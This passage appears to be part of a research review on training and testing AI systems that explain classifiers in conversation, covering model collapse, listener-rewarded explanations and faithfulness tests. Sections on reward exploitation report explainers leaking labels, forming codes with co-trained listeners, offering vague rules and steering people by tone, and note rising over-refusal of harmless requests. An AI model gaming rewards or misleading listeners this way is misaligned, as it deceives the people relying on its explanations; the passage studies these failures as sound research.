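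With 30 answers per model, a difference of 11 percentage points is about three answers, which could easily be chance. The two models also answered different questions, because each participant talked to only one of them, and one set may have been harder. The paper describes the annotators as well educated but doesn't mention expertise in AI, which they would need to judge statements about SHAP. The annotators agreed moderately on clarity (κ = 0.57) and somewhat better on correctness (κ = 0.675). The figure of 0.78, which appears twice, can't be an average of 30 yes-or-no ratings, so probably either the table has a small error or some ratings are missing.

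If the ratings are roughly right, one in six of EMCEE's answers was still wrong. A user who asked nine questions, about the average in that study, would get one or two wrong answers and couldn't easily tell which ones.

### Why more rounds eventually make the model worse

Repeatedly training a model on its own output can gradually make its text more uniform and less accurate, a problem known as model collapse. One cause is that rare examples disappear by chance. Suppose a user asks about a heat sensor in one of every 1,000 generated conversations. A round of 2,000 conversations would contain two such examples on average, but there is a 14% chance that it would contain none. The next model would then have no examples of the question to train on and may become less likely to generate it. Even if the rate stayed the same, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one of five rounds had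 no examples.

Zhang and colleagues observed a decline in EMCEE too. Without the repetition penalty, BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L rose at first, then fell sharply after the third round. Without the detector, they fell sharply after the fifth. With both, BLEU-4 dropped slightly after the fifth round and ROUGE-L levelled off around the sixth and seventh. So the two components delayed the decline, and stopping at five rounds avoided most of the remaining drop. In the earlier comparison, removing the penalty lowered the scores only slightly, which suggests that the team compared each version at its best round. The penalty may matter more when the best round to stop at is unknown.

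Newer studies confirm that a few rounds are enough to do harm. Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on its own documents for six rounds with a low-rank method like EMCEE's, each time starting from the previous model. The model wrote 80 documents per round and trained on 40 of them. Mitchell measured variety with an estimate of how much new information each word adds:

$$\hat{H}_K = \frac{n \log_2 n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Lambda_i}$$

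Here $n$ is the number of words, and $\Lambda_i$ is the length of the shortest sequence starting at word $i$ that hasn't occurred earlier in the document. Repetitive text has long matches with what came before, so its score is low.

After six rounds, documents from the model trained on a random selection scored 0.79 bits per word. When Mitchell instead kept the documents with the highest variety scores, the final documents scored 1.43 and had 42% more distinct three-word sequences. Two other filters, keeping the documents least predictable to the model itself and removing those with the most repeated four-word sequences, had no significant effect on vocabulary or repetition. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell from 73% to about 65% whichever filter Mitchell used, but scores on two other tests, of knowledge and mathematics, did not decline significantly.

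EMCEE's filter selects for truth rather than variety, so a builder could add a variety check like Mitchell's. That check needs no language model and takes less than a hundredth of a second for a 1,500-word document. The expert conversations average about 400 words, so if the generated ones are similar in length, the builder would have to join several to get a reliable score.

*Break Step* (2026) trained small models on 2,100 of their own texts per round, starting each round from the original model and carrying over only the text. The models still lost variety, some much faster than others, so the best number of rounds for LLaVA-1.5 may be wrong for another model.

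Restarting from the original model each round may help more to keep bad habits from growing. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as flattery or superstitious optimism, then repeatedly trained them on their own output. The traits mostly stayed the same or faded with ordinary fine-tuning that restarted from the original model each time. When models trained on generated documents, a trait grew stronger in only 12 of 270 trials, and growth generally made the text less coherent. With a method that trains a model to prefer its own recent answers over the original model's, traits reliably grew if each round continued from the last, but mostly didn't if each round restarted.

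EMCEE uses ordinary fine-tuning but continues from the previous model. These results don't directly cover that combination, but they suggest that training a model on its own output adds little by itself. If so, EMCEE's improvement must come mainly from outside the model, through the expert examples in the prompt and the detector's judgements.

### What the detector adds, and where it leads

The detector brings in knowledge from students, GPT-4 Turbo and the experts who checked the sentences. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analysed what such outside checks do over many rounds. They used linear regression, where a model's entire knowledge is a list of numbers $\theta$ and the right answer is known. A verifier with its own estimate $\theta_c$ accepts or rejects each generated data point, and the model retrains on the accepted ones.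 After $k$ rounds,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\theta^{k}-\theta_c\rVert^2 \;\le\; \rho^{2k}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\theta^{0}-\theta_c\rVert^2 + \text{noise}$$

where $\rho$ is a number between 0 and 1, and the noise shrinks as the number of accepted data points grows. The model therefore moves closer to the verifier's estimate with every round. At first this usually helps, because a decent verifier removes many random errors. In the long run, however, the model also takes on the verifier's errors, so its accuracy stops improving and may fall again.

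Yi and colleagues found the same early gains in a small language model that summarised news. In each of 15 rounds, the model trained on the top eighth of its summaries, ranked by ROUGE-1 score against human-written ones. Its score rose for several rounds and then levelled off, while a model trained without this filter hardly improved. The filter compared each summary with a human-written one, but generated questions about heatmaps have no correct human answer to compare with. In a separate test with handwritten digits, performance levelled off early or declined when the filter was weak.

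If EMCEE behaves similarly, more rounds would move it towards whatever the detector accepts. The detector is 79.5% accurate, so that could include false statements phrased in a way it tends to accept. A better detector would probably help more than further rounds. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) also notes that training on a model's own predictions can improve it under suitable conditions, so how well the conversations are checked deserves at least as much attention as how many there are.

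### An old base model

LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, and some of its weaknesses may explain why EMCEE's components were useful. A filter is more useful for a model that claims Grad-CAM has no limitations than for one that can list them. Recent chat models also repeat themselves less and, according to *LZ Penalty* (2025), largely no longer need a repetition penalty. This finding concerns repetition within one text, not similarity between 2,000 conversations.

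A builder in October 2026 could use a much stronger model to write the conversations and fine-tune a smaller one on them. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to write sentences for the detector but didn't test it as a source of conversations, so it is unclear whether a model benefits from writing its own training data or whether a better writer would have helped more. A stronger model would make fewer factual errors for the detector to catch, but it could still invent unrealistic users or describe a region of the heatmap that isn't red.

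## Can a model be trained on whether the listener understood?

Better training conversations would still teach the explainer model to write what an expert would write. A reply can do that perfectly yet leave the user believing that red means warm. The alternative is to reward an explanation for its effect, by giving it to a listener and measuring what the listener can then do.

### Scoring an explanation by its effect

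In this kind of training, an explainer writes an explanation for a listener, who can be a person or a second model. The listener then attempts a task that requires understanding the explanation, such as predicting the classifier's output. The reward is a number that measures how well the listener did, and training makes highly rewarded explanations more likely.

Teneggi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication*, built a system of this kind for image classifiers and called it PragmatiXs. The listener sees neither the photo nor the label and has to guess the label from the explanation. The explanation is a short list of claims from a fixed vocabulary, such as "yellow belly", each marked as true or false. An explanation $u$ of the label $\hat{y}$ for photo $x$ gets the score

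$$\text{score}(u) = \text{fidelity}(u, x) + \alpha \ln P_L(\hat{y} \mid u)$$

Fidelity is the share of claims that are true of the photo, with less credit for correctly stating that something is absent. $P_L(\hat{y} \mid u)$ is the probability that the listener assigns to the classifier's label, and $\alpha$ sets how much that probability counts. The team used $\alpha = 0.2$.

Suppose the classifier labels a photo "Siamese cat" and the listener knows the label is one of four cat breeds. One explanation lists fur, whiskers and a tail. All three claims are true, so fidelity is 1. But they fit every breed, so the listener gives "Siamese cat" a probability of 0.25, and the score is 1 + 0.2 × ln 0.25 = 0.72. Another explanation lists a pale body, a dark face and blue eyes. If the listener gives "Siamese cat" a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.98. An expert might have written either list, but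 only the second helps the listener much in identifying the label.

The ranking of the lists depends on the weight $\alpha$. If one of a list's three claims is false but the list makes the listener certain of the label, it scores 0.67, lower than the vague list. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the vague list's score would drop to 0.31 and the partly false list would score higher.

Fidelity here measures only whether a claim is true of the photo. If the photo shows blue eyes, mentioning them counts as a true claim even if the classifier ignored the eyes and responded to the sofa, so the score doesn't measure method faithfulness. Teneggi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future versions could count only features that demonstrably affect the classifier's predictions.

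### Two ways to train on a score

Preference optimisation needs only pairs of explanations and a record of which was better. PragmatiXs uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{S(u^+)}{S_{\text{ref}}(u^+)} - \beta \ln \frac{S(u^-)}{S_{\text{ref}}(u^-)}\right)$$

$S(u^+)$ and $S(u^-)$ are the probabilities the explainer gives the better and the worse explanation, $S_{\text{ref}}$ is an earlier copy of the explainer, and $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the better explanation gains probability relative to the worse one. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the explainer can move from the earlier copy. The method needs only comparisons between explanations, which people could provide, so it doesn't require a model of how people listen.

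Reinforcement learning uses the scores directly. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the three 2026 studies below use in some form, the explainer writes several explanations of the same thing. The software subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes explanations that scored above average more likely and those that scored below average less likely.

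PragmatiXs starts with an untrained explainer and an untrained listener and trains them in turn. In each round, the explainer writes four explanations per photo. Ranking these by score gives six preference pairs, which are used to train the explainer with DPO. The improved explainer then writes eight more explanations per photo, and the listener is trained to guess the classifier's label from them.

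Teneggi and colleagues compared this with an explainer trained for fidelity alone. They used photos of 200 bird species, photos from 300 everyday categories, and chest X-rays that a classifier had sorted by whether they showed lung opacity.

| Images | Claims per explanation | Listener correct, fidelity only | Listener correct, PragmatiXs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 6 | 13.5% | 52.8% |
| Everyday categories | 12 | 33.7% | 67.1% |
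| Chest X-rays | 4 | 84.6% | 98.7% |

An existing method, V-IP, reached 26.2% on birds and 51.1% on everyday categories, although it did better than PragmatiXs when explanations were much longer. Rewarding the listener's success produced large gains, but the listener in this table is a neural network trained alongside the explainer.

### A listener that knows more than people do

To test whether people benefit too, the team recruited 40 adults online. The participants first studied pictures of five bird species, labelled Bird A to Bird E so that the real names provided no clues. Then they identified 20 birds from lists of claims, without seeing the birds.

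People did better overall with PragmatiXs than with the fidelity-only lists, but human and neural listeners can still differ widely. The neural listener recognised the American goldfinch from PragmatiXs's explanations every time, while people recognised it 52% of the time. The explanation mentioned yellow colouring, a black eye and a short bill, which also describe the Wilson's warbler, another of the five birds. The neural listener had seen thousands of these lists and could learn which combinations the explainer used for each species.

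The team also trained an explainer for a simulated listener set to favour claims about the head, colours and patterns, because people can find bills and tails hard to tell apart. Its goldfinch explanation mentioned the black wings and forehead, and 79% of answers were correct. But for Wilson's warbler, the restriction removed useful claims about the bill, and accuracy fell from 60% to 36%. Each percentage is based on about 32 answers. The researchers also chose the five species from those that the neural listeners identified best, so the study doesn't show how well a neural listener's success predicts a person's in general.

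One remedy is to train a model of the listener on people's decisions. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, but for a different task, in which people judge whether a person or an AI wrote a short social media post. The explainer gives hints about what to look for, such as informal phrases or evenly balanced sentences, but may not give a verdict.

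Over four months, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions with hints written by three commercial language models. The volunteers were right 51.3% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The team then trained a simulator to predict how people would decide. A frozen language model turns each post and its hints into a list of numbers, and five small networks use these numbers to estimate how likely a person is to answer "AI". The simulator averages their estimates.

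On posts left out of its training, the simulator predicted 71.0% of individual decisions, compared with 60.8% for a version given only the posts. The hints therefore affect its predictions, which is necessary for choosing between them. Because people disagree about the same post, a perfect score is impossible, and Shu and colleagues put the maximum at 72.9%. But they calculated this limit from only about four decisions for each combination of post and hints. With that few decisions, the most common answer would match 69% of them even if everyone had flipped a coin. The real limit is probably below 70%, so the simulator's score looks surprisingly high and is worth checking on new decisions.

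The reward for a set of hints is $1 + \ln q$, where $q$ is the simulated probability that a person decides correctly. Hints with $q = 0.6$ get a reward of 0.49, and hints with $q = 0.3$ get −0.20. The team used GRPO with groups of eight to train Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters, and compared it with versions of the same model trained in three other ways. In the comparison, 693 new participants judged unseen posts, each with hints from one of the four versions. The percentages below are estimates adjusted for differences between posts and participants.

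| What the training rewarded | All posts | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions by the simulator of people | 63.7% | 66.6% | 60.7% |
| Correct decisions by a simulator trained on a language model's decisions | 55.1% | 61.8% | 48.2% |
| Correct verdicts by the explainer itself | 54.6% | 61.0% | 48.1% |
| Hints that a language model judge preferred | 51.0% | 57.6% | 44.3% |

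The comparison between the first two rows is the most useful for anyone who wants to simulate laypeople. For the second row, Shu and colleagues had Qwen play the participant and make the same number of decisions. It was right 76.4% of the time, far more often than the volunteers. Qwen could already recognise AI-written text, so its decisions showed little about which hints help someone who can't. A language model that plays a layperson looking at a heatmap would probably have the same fault, because it can already tell that the camera didn't measure heat.

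The experiment had no group without hints, so it shows that the first version was better than the others but not how much it helped. The hints also explain features of a post, not another AI system's decisions. The method would apply to classifiers if the simulated person had to predict the classifier's output instead of who wrote a post.

### When a model explains itself

An explainer model's only information about a cat classifier is the evidence in its context, and nothing the explainer writes changes the classifier. But when a language model explains its own behaviour, the same weights produce both the behaviour and the explanation, so training can make them agree by changing either one. Software can also collect as many examples of the behaviour as needed.

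In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) used this to train Llama 3.1 8B to describe itself more accurately. They first fine-tuned it to imitate 100 imaginary coins, each with its own probability of heads. The training data included flips from every coin but stated the probability for only 50 of them. The model could imitate the other 50 but couldn't report their probabilities.

Self-CTRL trained the model on 40 of those other coins by comparing each stated probability with flips that the model itself had produced. If it produced 70 heads in 100 flips, stating 0.7 would earn a reward of

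$$0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 = -0.61$$

and stating 0.5 would earn −0.69. The team measured the match between stated probabilities and flips with $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match and negative if naming the average for every coin would have been better. It rose from −0.23 to 0.65 on the 40 coins. On ten coins that Self-CTRL never used, it reached 0.64, about the same as for a model trained on the true probabilities of the other 90 coins (0.62).

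Explanations in words are harder to score. In a second experiment, the model stated a rule for how it handles a category of requests, such as requests involving discrimination, and separately answered a request from that category. Pres and colleagues wanted judges to estimate how likely the answer was under the stated rule, but these estimates varied too little to train on. They instead asked the judges whether the answer complied with the rule, and consider this substitution their biggest limitation. The reward was the average verdict of eight judges, all copies of the same model with different moral outlooks.

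Prediction was used only after training, as a test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted which of 400 borderline requests the model would refuse. With the original model's rules, Gemini did slightly worse than with no rules, while the trained model's rules removed 81% of its errors. Gemini also wrote new requests that the model would refuse according to the rules. The original model refused 36% of them and the trained model refused 92%.

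After training, the model's rules made its behavior easier to predict, partly because the rules became narrower. When asked about requests involving its identity or human control over AI, the trained model answered that it would not explain how to hack credit card systems. That may be true, and a reader could infer that the model would agree to nearly everything else, including a request for a company policy that gives an AI assistant the final say. But the rule hardly mentions the subject of the question, so it is a poor answer even if it helps readers predict what the model will do.

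Instead, training the behaviour to match the rules reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded on a standard test from 15% to 0.5%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%. Someone explaining a cat classifier would have to retrain it to change its behaviour in this way.

Training can also do without a listener. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted a word or hint into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. The reward is 1 if the explanation mentions an insertion that changed the answer or leaves out one that didn't, and 0 otherwise.

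In one of their examples, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. Then the researchers add the word "secretly". If the model now answers that Jordan wants to take the credit, an explanation that doesn't mention the secrecy scores zero, however sensible it sounds.

The team measured the correlation between influence and mention, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect link. Before training, models rarely disclosed such influences. After reinforcement learning with random inserted words, the correlation reached 0.54 for Llama 3.1 and 0.40 for Qwen3, both with 8 billion parameters. With hints such as a teacher's opinion about the answer, Cheah and colleagues report 0.66 and 0.61. They give the same two figures for a different test with these hints, so one pair may be a misprint.

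In that other test, ordinary fine-tuning taught the models to predict whether an insertion had changed their answer, but they still failed to mention the insertion when they explained their answers. Recognising an influence and disclosing it seem to be separate skills, and imitating yes-or-no labels taught the models only the first.

These gains are less certain than they look. The researchers determined which insertions mattered before training and didn't check again as the model changed, so its decisions may just have shifted to match the old labels. Explanations also became shorter, perhaps because a shorter explanation is less likely to mention something irrelevant.

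The same test would work on the cat classifier. Software could cover the sofa, run the classifier again, and reward the explainer for mentioning the sofa if, and only if, the label changes. This would add the check on the classifier that PragmatiXs lacks, and would require one more run of the classifier per question.

### Earning the reward without explaining

A listener's success doesn't prove that the listener understood. The simplest trick is to give the answer away. In an experiment by Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, one language model summarises a passage and another uses the summary to answer a question about it. The summariser could succeed by copying out the whole passage. The researchers therefore subtract a penalty for length:

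$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,\text{ROUGE}(a, a^*) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{length of summary}}{\text{length of passage}}$$

Here ROUGE compares the listener's answer $a$ with the correct answer $a^*$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the length penalty. With this penalty, the summariser began to drop small words, as in a telegram. Penalising text to which the listener assigned low probability kept the grammar closer to normal. A builder who only limits length could therefore get short explanations that laypeople find hard to read.

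For a classifier, giving the answer away means naming the label. PragmatiXs prevents this with its fixed vocabulary. For the X-rays, Teneggi and colleagues left out the claim "lung opacity" because it was the label. Free text is harder to filter. A filter could block the words "Siamese cat" but would miss "the breed named after the old name for Thailand".

An explainer and a listener that train together can also develop a code. On the bird photos, PragmatiXs's explainer gave photos of the same species more similar lists than the photos warranted. Teneggi and colleagues expected this, since using the same list for every photo with a given label is an easy way to cooperate. But such a list describes the species more than the photo, and it can't explain to a user why a particular photo got its label. Stöpler and colleagues froze their listener so that it couldn't adapt to the explainer's habits,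 although they note that an explainer can still exploit a frozen listener's quirks.

The hints about AI-written posts leaked the answer more subtly, since their wording could suggest a verdict they could not state. When the hints for an AI-written post used words like "polished" or "balanced", volunteers in the first data collection were right 65.3% of the time, compared with 37.3% when the hints pointed to typos or awkward phrasing. Many volunteers may have just followed the tone of the hints. After training, hints for one human-written post pointed to "grammatical awkwardness", which strongly suggests that a person wrote it.

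A model can raise people's accuracy this way as long as its guess is usually right. On posts where it guesses wrong, the same skill would mislead people, so a fair test should report those posts separately. The danger would be greater if the model were rewarded for getting people to agree with the AI system, because it would then be rewarded for persuasion whether or not the system was right. Shu and colleagues describe earlier methods that selected explanations to bring people's decisions into line with an AI's recommendation.

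Vague explanations can also earn a reward. With Self-CTRL, models tended to report that they follow the principle "be safe", which fits almost any behaviour. Pres and colleagues responded by asking for concrete criteria, separating the categories of requests, and using judges with opposing outlooks, who are less likely to interpret a vague rule the same way. The training data also had to include requests that the model refuses. Qwen3 agreed to nearly everything, so a precise rule had no advantage over a vague one on its data.

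For explanations of classifiers, the best protection is probably to test the listener on other photos. If the explainer says that the sofa mattered, the listener can predict that removing it will change the label. Knowing the first photo's label doesn't help the listener make that prediction.

### From one explanation to a conversation

All five studies reward a single message, and none trains a model to hold a conversation of several turns about an AI system. Rewarding each message separately would discourage useful turns that give the listener no information. For example, a user learns nothing from being asked what they think the red area means, but their answer could reveal the belief about heat and make the next explanation much better.

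The reward therefore has to come at the end of the conversation. The explainer model could discuss one photo with a simulated layperson, who would then predict the classifier's output on other photos. If the simulated layperson also took this test before the conversation, the reward could be based on the improvement. Every reply would share that reward, so it would take many conversations to work out which replies had helped.

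Recorded dialogues between experts and laypeople could help build the simulated layperson. This proposal would use the participants' messages from the 60 heatmap conversations, which imitating the experts leaves unused. The loss would count only these messages, so the model would learn to ask questions such as whether a heat sensor is required. With about 820 messages from 60 people, it could learn the tone and the common misconceptions, but it would probably also repeat itself.

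The simulated listener must learn and misunderstand like a layperson, as well as ask questions like one. Its test answers should come from a model of real people's decisions, as in the work on AI-written posts. The 2023 experiment recorded such decisions when participants picked the best of three classifiers before and after the chat. But with 60 people and five photos, it collected only 300 choices made after a conversation. Shu and colleagues collected about 70 times as many decisions, but their volunteers needed only a few clicks for each one, whereas each conversation took 15 minutes.

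A builder with a limited budget could record many short exchanges instead of whole conversations. Each participant would ask one question about a heatmap, read one of two replies, and then predict the classifier's output on a new photo. These predictions would give direct evidence of which reply helped, and the two replies would form a pair for preference optimisation.

Before training against a simulated layperson, the builder should check that the simulation makes the same mistakes as real people. It should score about as badly as real participants do before the conversation, and keep answering as if red means warm until a reply addresses that idea. Testing it on conversations from participants who weren't in its training data would show whether its answers change at the same points as theirs. The explainer model may still learn to give explanations that improve the simulation's answers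 but don't help people, so the final test has to use real people.

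## How can one test whether a conversational explanation is faithful?

A test with real people can show that an explanation failed, but it often can't show whether the static explanation or the explainer model caused the failure. The builder therefore needs separate tests for method faithfulness, response faithfulness and factual correctness. These tests need few or no participants, so the builder can run them first.

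### Testing the static explanation

A sanity check tests whether a heatmap depends on what the classifier has learned. The tester replaces the classifier's trained weights with random numbers, so that it no longer recognises anything, and runs the explanation method again. If the new heatmap looks like the old one, the method was probably responding to the photo alone. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which some methods gave similar outputs even after researchers changed the model's weights or its training labels. Passing the check shows that a heatmap depends on the classifier, but doesn't prove that the heatmap is right.

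A perturbation test checks a single heatmap. The tester hides the region that the heatmap marks as most important, runs the classifier again, and compares the drop in score with the drops from hiding other regions of the same size. If the heatmap marks a cat's head, but covering the head lowers the probability of "Siamese cat" from 0.92 to 0.88 while covering the sofa lowers it to 0.35, the heatmap marked the wrong region as most important.

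A photo with a grey rectangle in it is unlike anything the classifier saw in training, so part of the drop may come from the rectangle. Replacing the sofa with a realistic carpet would be a fairer test. Tests that delete, mask or replace parts of the input will probably also favour attribution methods that calculate importance the same way, a family described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026).

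### Checking an answer claim by claim

Response faithfulness is easier to test, because the tester has both the answer and the tool output it should match. Imagine a classifier that gives loan applicants an average approval score of 0.60 and gives one applicant 0.40. SHAP divides the difference among four features:

| Feature | Applicant's value | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|
| Existing debt | $18,000 | −0.25 |
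| Income | $52,000 | +0.10 |
| Loan amount | $15,000 | −0.09 |
| Years in current job | 6 | +0.04 |

The applicant asks what went wrong, and the explainer model replies: "Your existing debt hurt your application most. Your income also counted against you, as did the size of the loan. People with large debts miss more payments." The tester, or a second language model, splits the reply into single claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense by itself.

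| Claim | Evidence in the SHAP table | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existing debt lowered the score. | −0.25 | Supported |
| Existing debt had the largest effect. | Largest score, ignoring signs | Supported |
| Income lowered the score. | +0.10 | Contradicted |
| The loan amount lowered the score. | −0.09 | Supported |
| People with large debts miss more payments. | None | Unsupported |

Three of the five claims are supported, so the answer scores 60%. A test should count unsupported and contradicted claims separately. The unsupported claim, about missed payments, may well be true, and experts could check it. The contradicted claim reverses the sign for income, which could lead the applicant to think that a higher income would hurt the next application. A test should also measure how many of the important features the answer covers, because an answer that mentions only the debt would otherwise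 score 100%.

Ordinary software can check signs and rankings once the claims are in a fixed format. Only the looser claims require a judgement.

Reversed signs also occur in practice. Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, took 20 exchanges from an earlier study in which people had asked a template-based dialogue system about loan and diabetes predictions. The team had an OpenAI model write new answers from the same information, and nine experts and eleven laypeople rated both versions from 1 to 5. The ratings below are for what the team calls factual correctness, but they are closer to response faithfulness because raters had to count anything that wasn't in the supplied context as incorrect.

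| Answers | Experts: template | Experts: language model | Laypeople: template | Laypeople: language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| About SHAP scores | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |

The SHAP charts caused the most trouble. The designers had flipped the axis so that positive bars always pointed towards a good outcome. The prompt included an explanation of this, but the language model still sometimes treated blue bars as negative. Experts penalised these answers heavily. Laypeople didn't rate the two versions significantly differently, and they preferred the language model's answers even for SHAP.

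Only five of the exchanges were about SHAP. Feustel and colleagues calculated agreement on correctness from the three most consistent raters in each group, but it was still close to chance (0.02 among the experts and 0.04 among the laypeople, where 1 is perfect). Asking people for one overall impression of an answer's correctness seems to be a poor test. Showing them one claim beside one number would probably give more consistent results.

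### Checking general facts

A SHAP table can't show whether people with large debts miss more payments or whether Grad-CAM measures heat, so experts have to rate such claims, preferably one at a time and without knowing which system wrote them. They should also be able to abstain, because someone who knows LIME well may not know SHAP.

A trained detector, such as the one in EMCEE, is cheaper but distorts the result. Take 100 claims, 20 of them false, and a detector that is right 80% of the time on both true and false claims. It flags 16 of the 20 false claims and 16 of the 80 true ones. The developer sees 32 flagged claims and overestimates the error rate by more than half. If the detector's accuracy is known, a simple correction recovers the true rate:

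$$\frac{0.32 - 0.20}{0.80 - 0.20} = 0.20$$

Here 0.32 is the share of all claims the detector flags, 0.20 is the share of true claims it flags, and 0.80 is the share of false claims it flags. The correction works only if the detector is as accurate on the new answers as it was on its test sentences. Experts should therefore label a sample of answers from the system under test.

### Can the listener predict the explained model?

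Checking claims shows whether an answer matches the evidence, while a simulatability test measures whether the answer tells the listener anything about how the explained model behaves. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran simulatability tests with 32 trained undergraduates, two classifiers and five explanation methods. One classifier labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used a table of personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

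In one forward simulation test, participants first studied 16 examples with the classifier's predictions but no explanations, then predicted the classifier's output on 16 or 32 new inputs. They then saw the 16 examples again with explanations and repeated their predictions on the same new inputs. The test measures how much the explanations helped by how much participants' accuracy rose between the two rounds.

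In the counterfactual simulation test, participants saw an input, its correct label, the classifier's prediction and a slightly altered version of the input. They predicted the classifier's output for the altered version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

Four design choices make these tests harder to pass by accident:

- The explained inputs and the test inputs are different, so an explanation can't simply contain the answer.
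- Participants make predictions without explanations first, which gives a baseline.
- The classifier is right on half of the inputs and wrong on the other half, so giving the correct label for every input earns only 50%.
- Participants have to answer every question, so a method can't look good by covering only a few easy cases.

In the counterfactual test, the prediction also stayed the same for half of the altered inputs, so repeating the original prediction earned 50% too.

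Participants completed 39 tests and gave 2,166 answers. Before seeing explanations, they were right 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on the income data. LIME raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on the income data but by only one point on reviews. A method that compares the input with similar known cases, called prototypes, raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by almost 10 points. No other method had a clear effect. Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons with the baseline, four for each method, so one would be expected to look significant by chance. The margins of error were about nine points either way, so the methods without a clear effect may still help a little.

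In one case where the explanations fell short, the classifier rated a review that called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events" as positive, but replacing three words with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid" switched its output to negative. LIME had listed the three original words but given them tiny weights, so its output gave readers no reason to expect the switch, and only 7 of 13 answers were correct.

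Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system had made its prediction. These ratings didn't predict whether participants got the next question right. An explanation that combined four methods got some of the highest ratings but didn't clearly improve accuracy. A builder who only asks users whether an explanation was good could easily choose the wrong one.

In the forward test, participants studied the same 16 examples twice, and the second look alone could have helped them. An experiment with an explainer model should include a control group that sees the examples again without a conversation.

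### Precision and generality

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) adapted counterfactual simulation to explanations in ordinary language. The paper tested language models that explained their own answers, but the method also works when one model explains another. In one example, a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect the model to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" too.

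For each explanation, a language model writes related questions, known as counterfactuals. A person works out which answer the explanation implies for each one, and drops the questions for which it implies none. For the remaining set $C^*$, precision is the share of questions where the person's expectation $h(x')$ matches the model's real answer $o_{x'}$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbb{1}[h(x') = o_{x'}]$$

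Generality measures how varied these questions are. It is one minus their average similarity $\alpha$, taken over all pairs:

$$\text{generality} = 1 - \frac{1}{|C^*|(|C^*|-1)}\sum_{x' \neq x''} \alpha(x', x'')$$

In this example, the generated questions might be whether penguins, sparrows, geese and bats can fly. The question about bats is excluded because bats aren't birds, so the explanation implies nothing about them. If the model answers "yes" for sparrows and geese but "no" for penguins, precision is 2/3. One way to measure the similarity of two questions is to divide the number of words they share by the number of distinct words they contain between them, ignoring common words such as "can". The questions about sparrows and geese share "fly" and contain three distinct words, so their similarity is 1/3. The other pairs have the same similarity, and generality is 2/3.

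An explanation that claimed only that birds of prey can fly might lead to questions about hawks, falcons and owls. It would get a precision of 1 and the same generality of 2/3, although it covers far fewer birds, because this measure of generality compares words rather than meanings. Chen and colleagues also used a measure that compares sentence meanings, which should reduce the problem.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached an average precision of 80% on yes-or-no questions that require several facts. In one case, GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork for religious reasons. It then said that pork belly would not be hard to find there. The explanation sounds sensible, but it misleads anyone who uses it to predict GPT-4's answers.

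People rated how plausible each explanation was, and the correlation between plausibility and precision was only about 0.02. Disagreement among raters doesn't fully explain this, since the correlation between different people's ratings was about 0.38. Training a model to write explanations that people approve of may therefore not improve precision. Precision and generality were also unrelated, so a test should report both.

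### When the explanation contains the answer

Rewarding an explainer for its listener's success can lead it to give the answer away, a problem known as label leakage. A simulatability test has the same weakness if it asks about the same input that was explained.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, estimated that human explanations leaked the answer about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. They didn't consider leakage a fault in itself, but they wanted a score that doesn't reward it.

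Their solution uses a simulator, a language model that predicts the explained model's output. It makes three predictions for every example: from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If the explanation alone is enough for a correct prediction, the example counts as leaking. The software then calculates, separately for leaking and non-leaking examples, how much the explanation improved accuracy over the input alone, and averages the two results:

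$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1)$$

$\text{LAS}_1$ is the improvement for leaking examples and $\text{LAS}_0$ is the improvement for the others. Here is an invented result for 100 explanations:

| Explanations | Number | Correct from input alone | Correct from both | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 50 | 78 | +0.35 |
| Not leaking | 20 | 12 | 10 | −0.10 |
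| All | 100 | 62 | 88 | +0.26 |

Without the adjustment, the explanations seem to raise accuracy by 26 percentage points. The adjusted score is (0.35 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.125, because the explanations that didn't give away the answer made predictions slightly worse. The score's weakness is that the smaller group counts as much as the larger one. If 97 of 100 explanations give away the answer, the other three determine half of the score.

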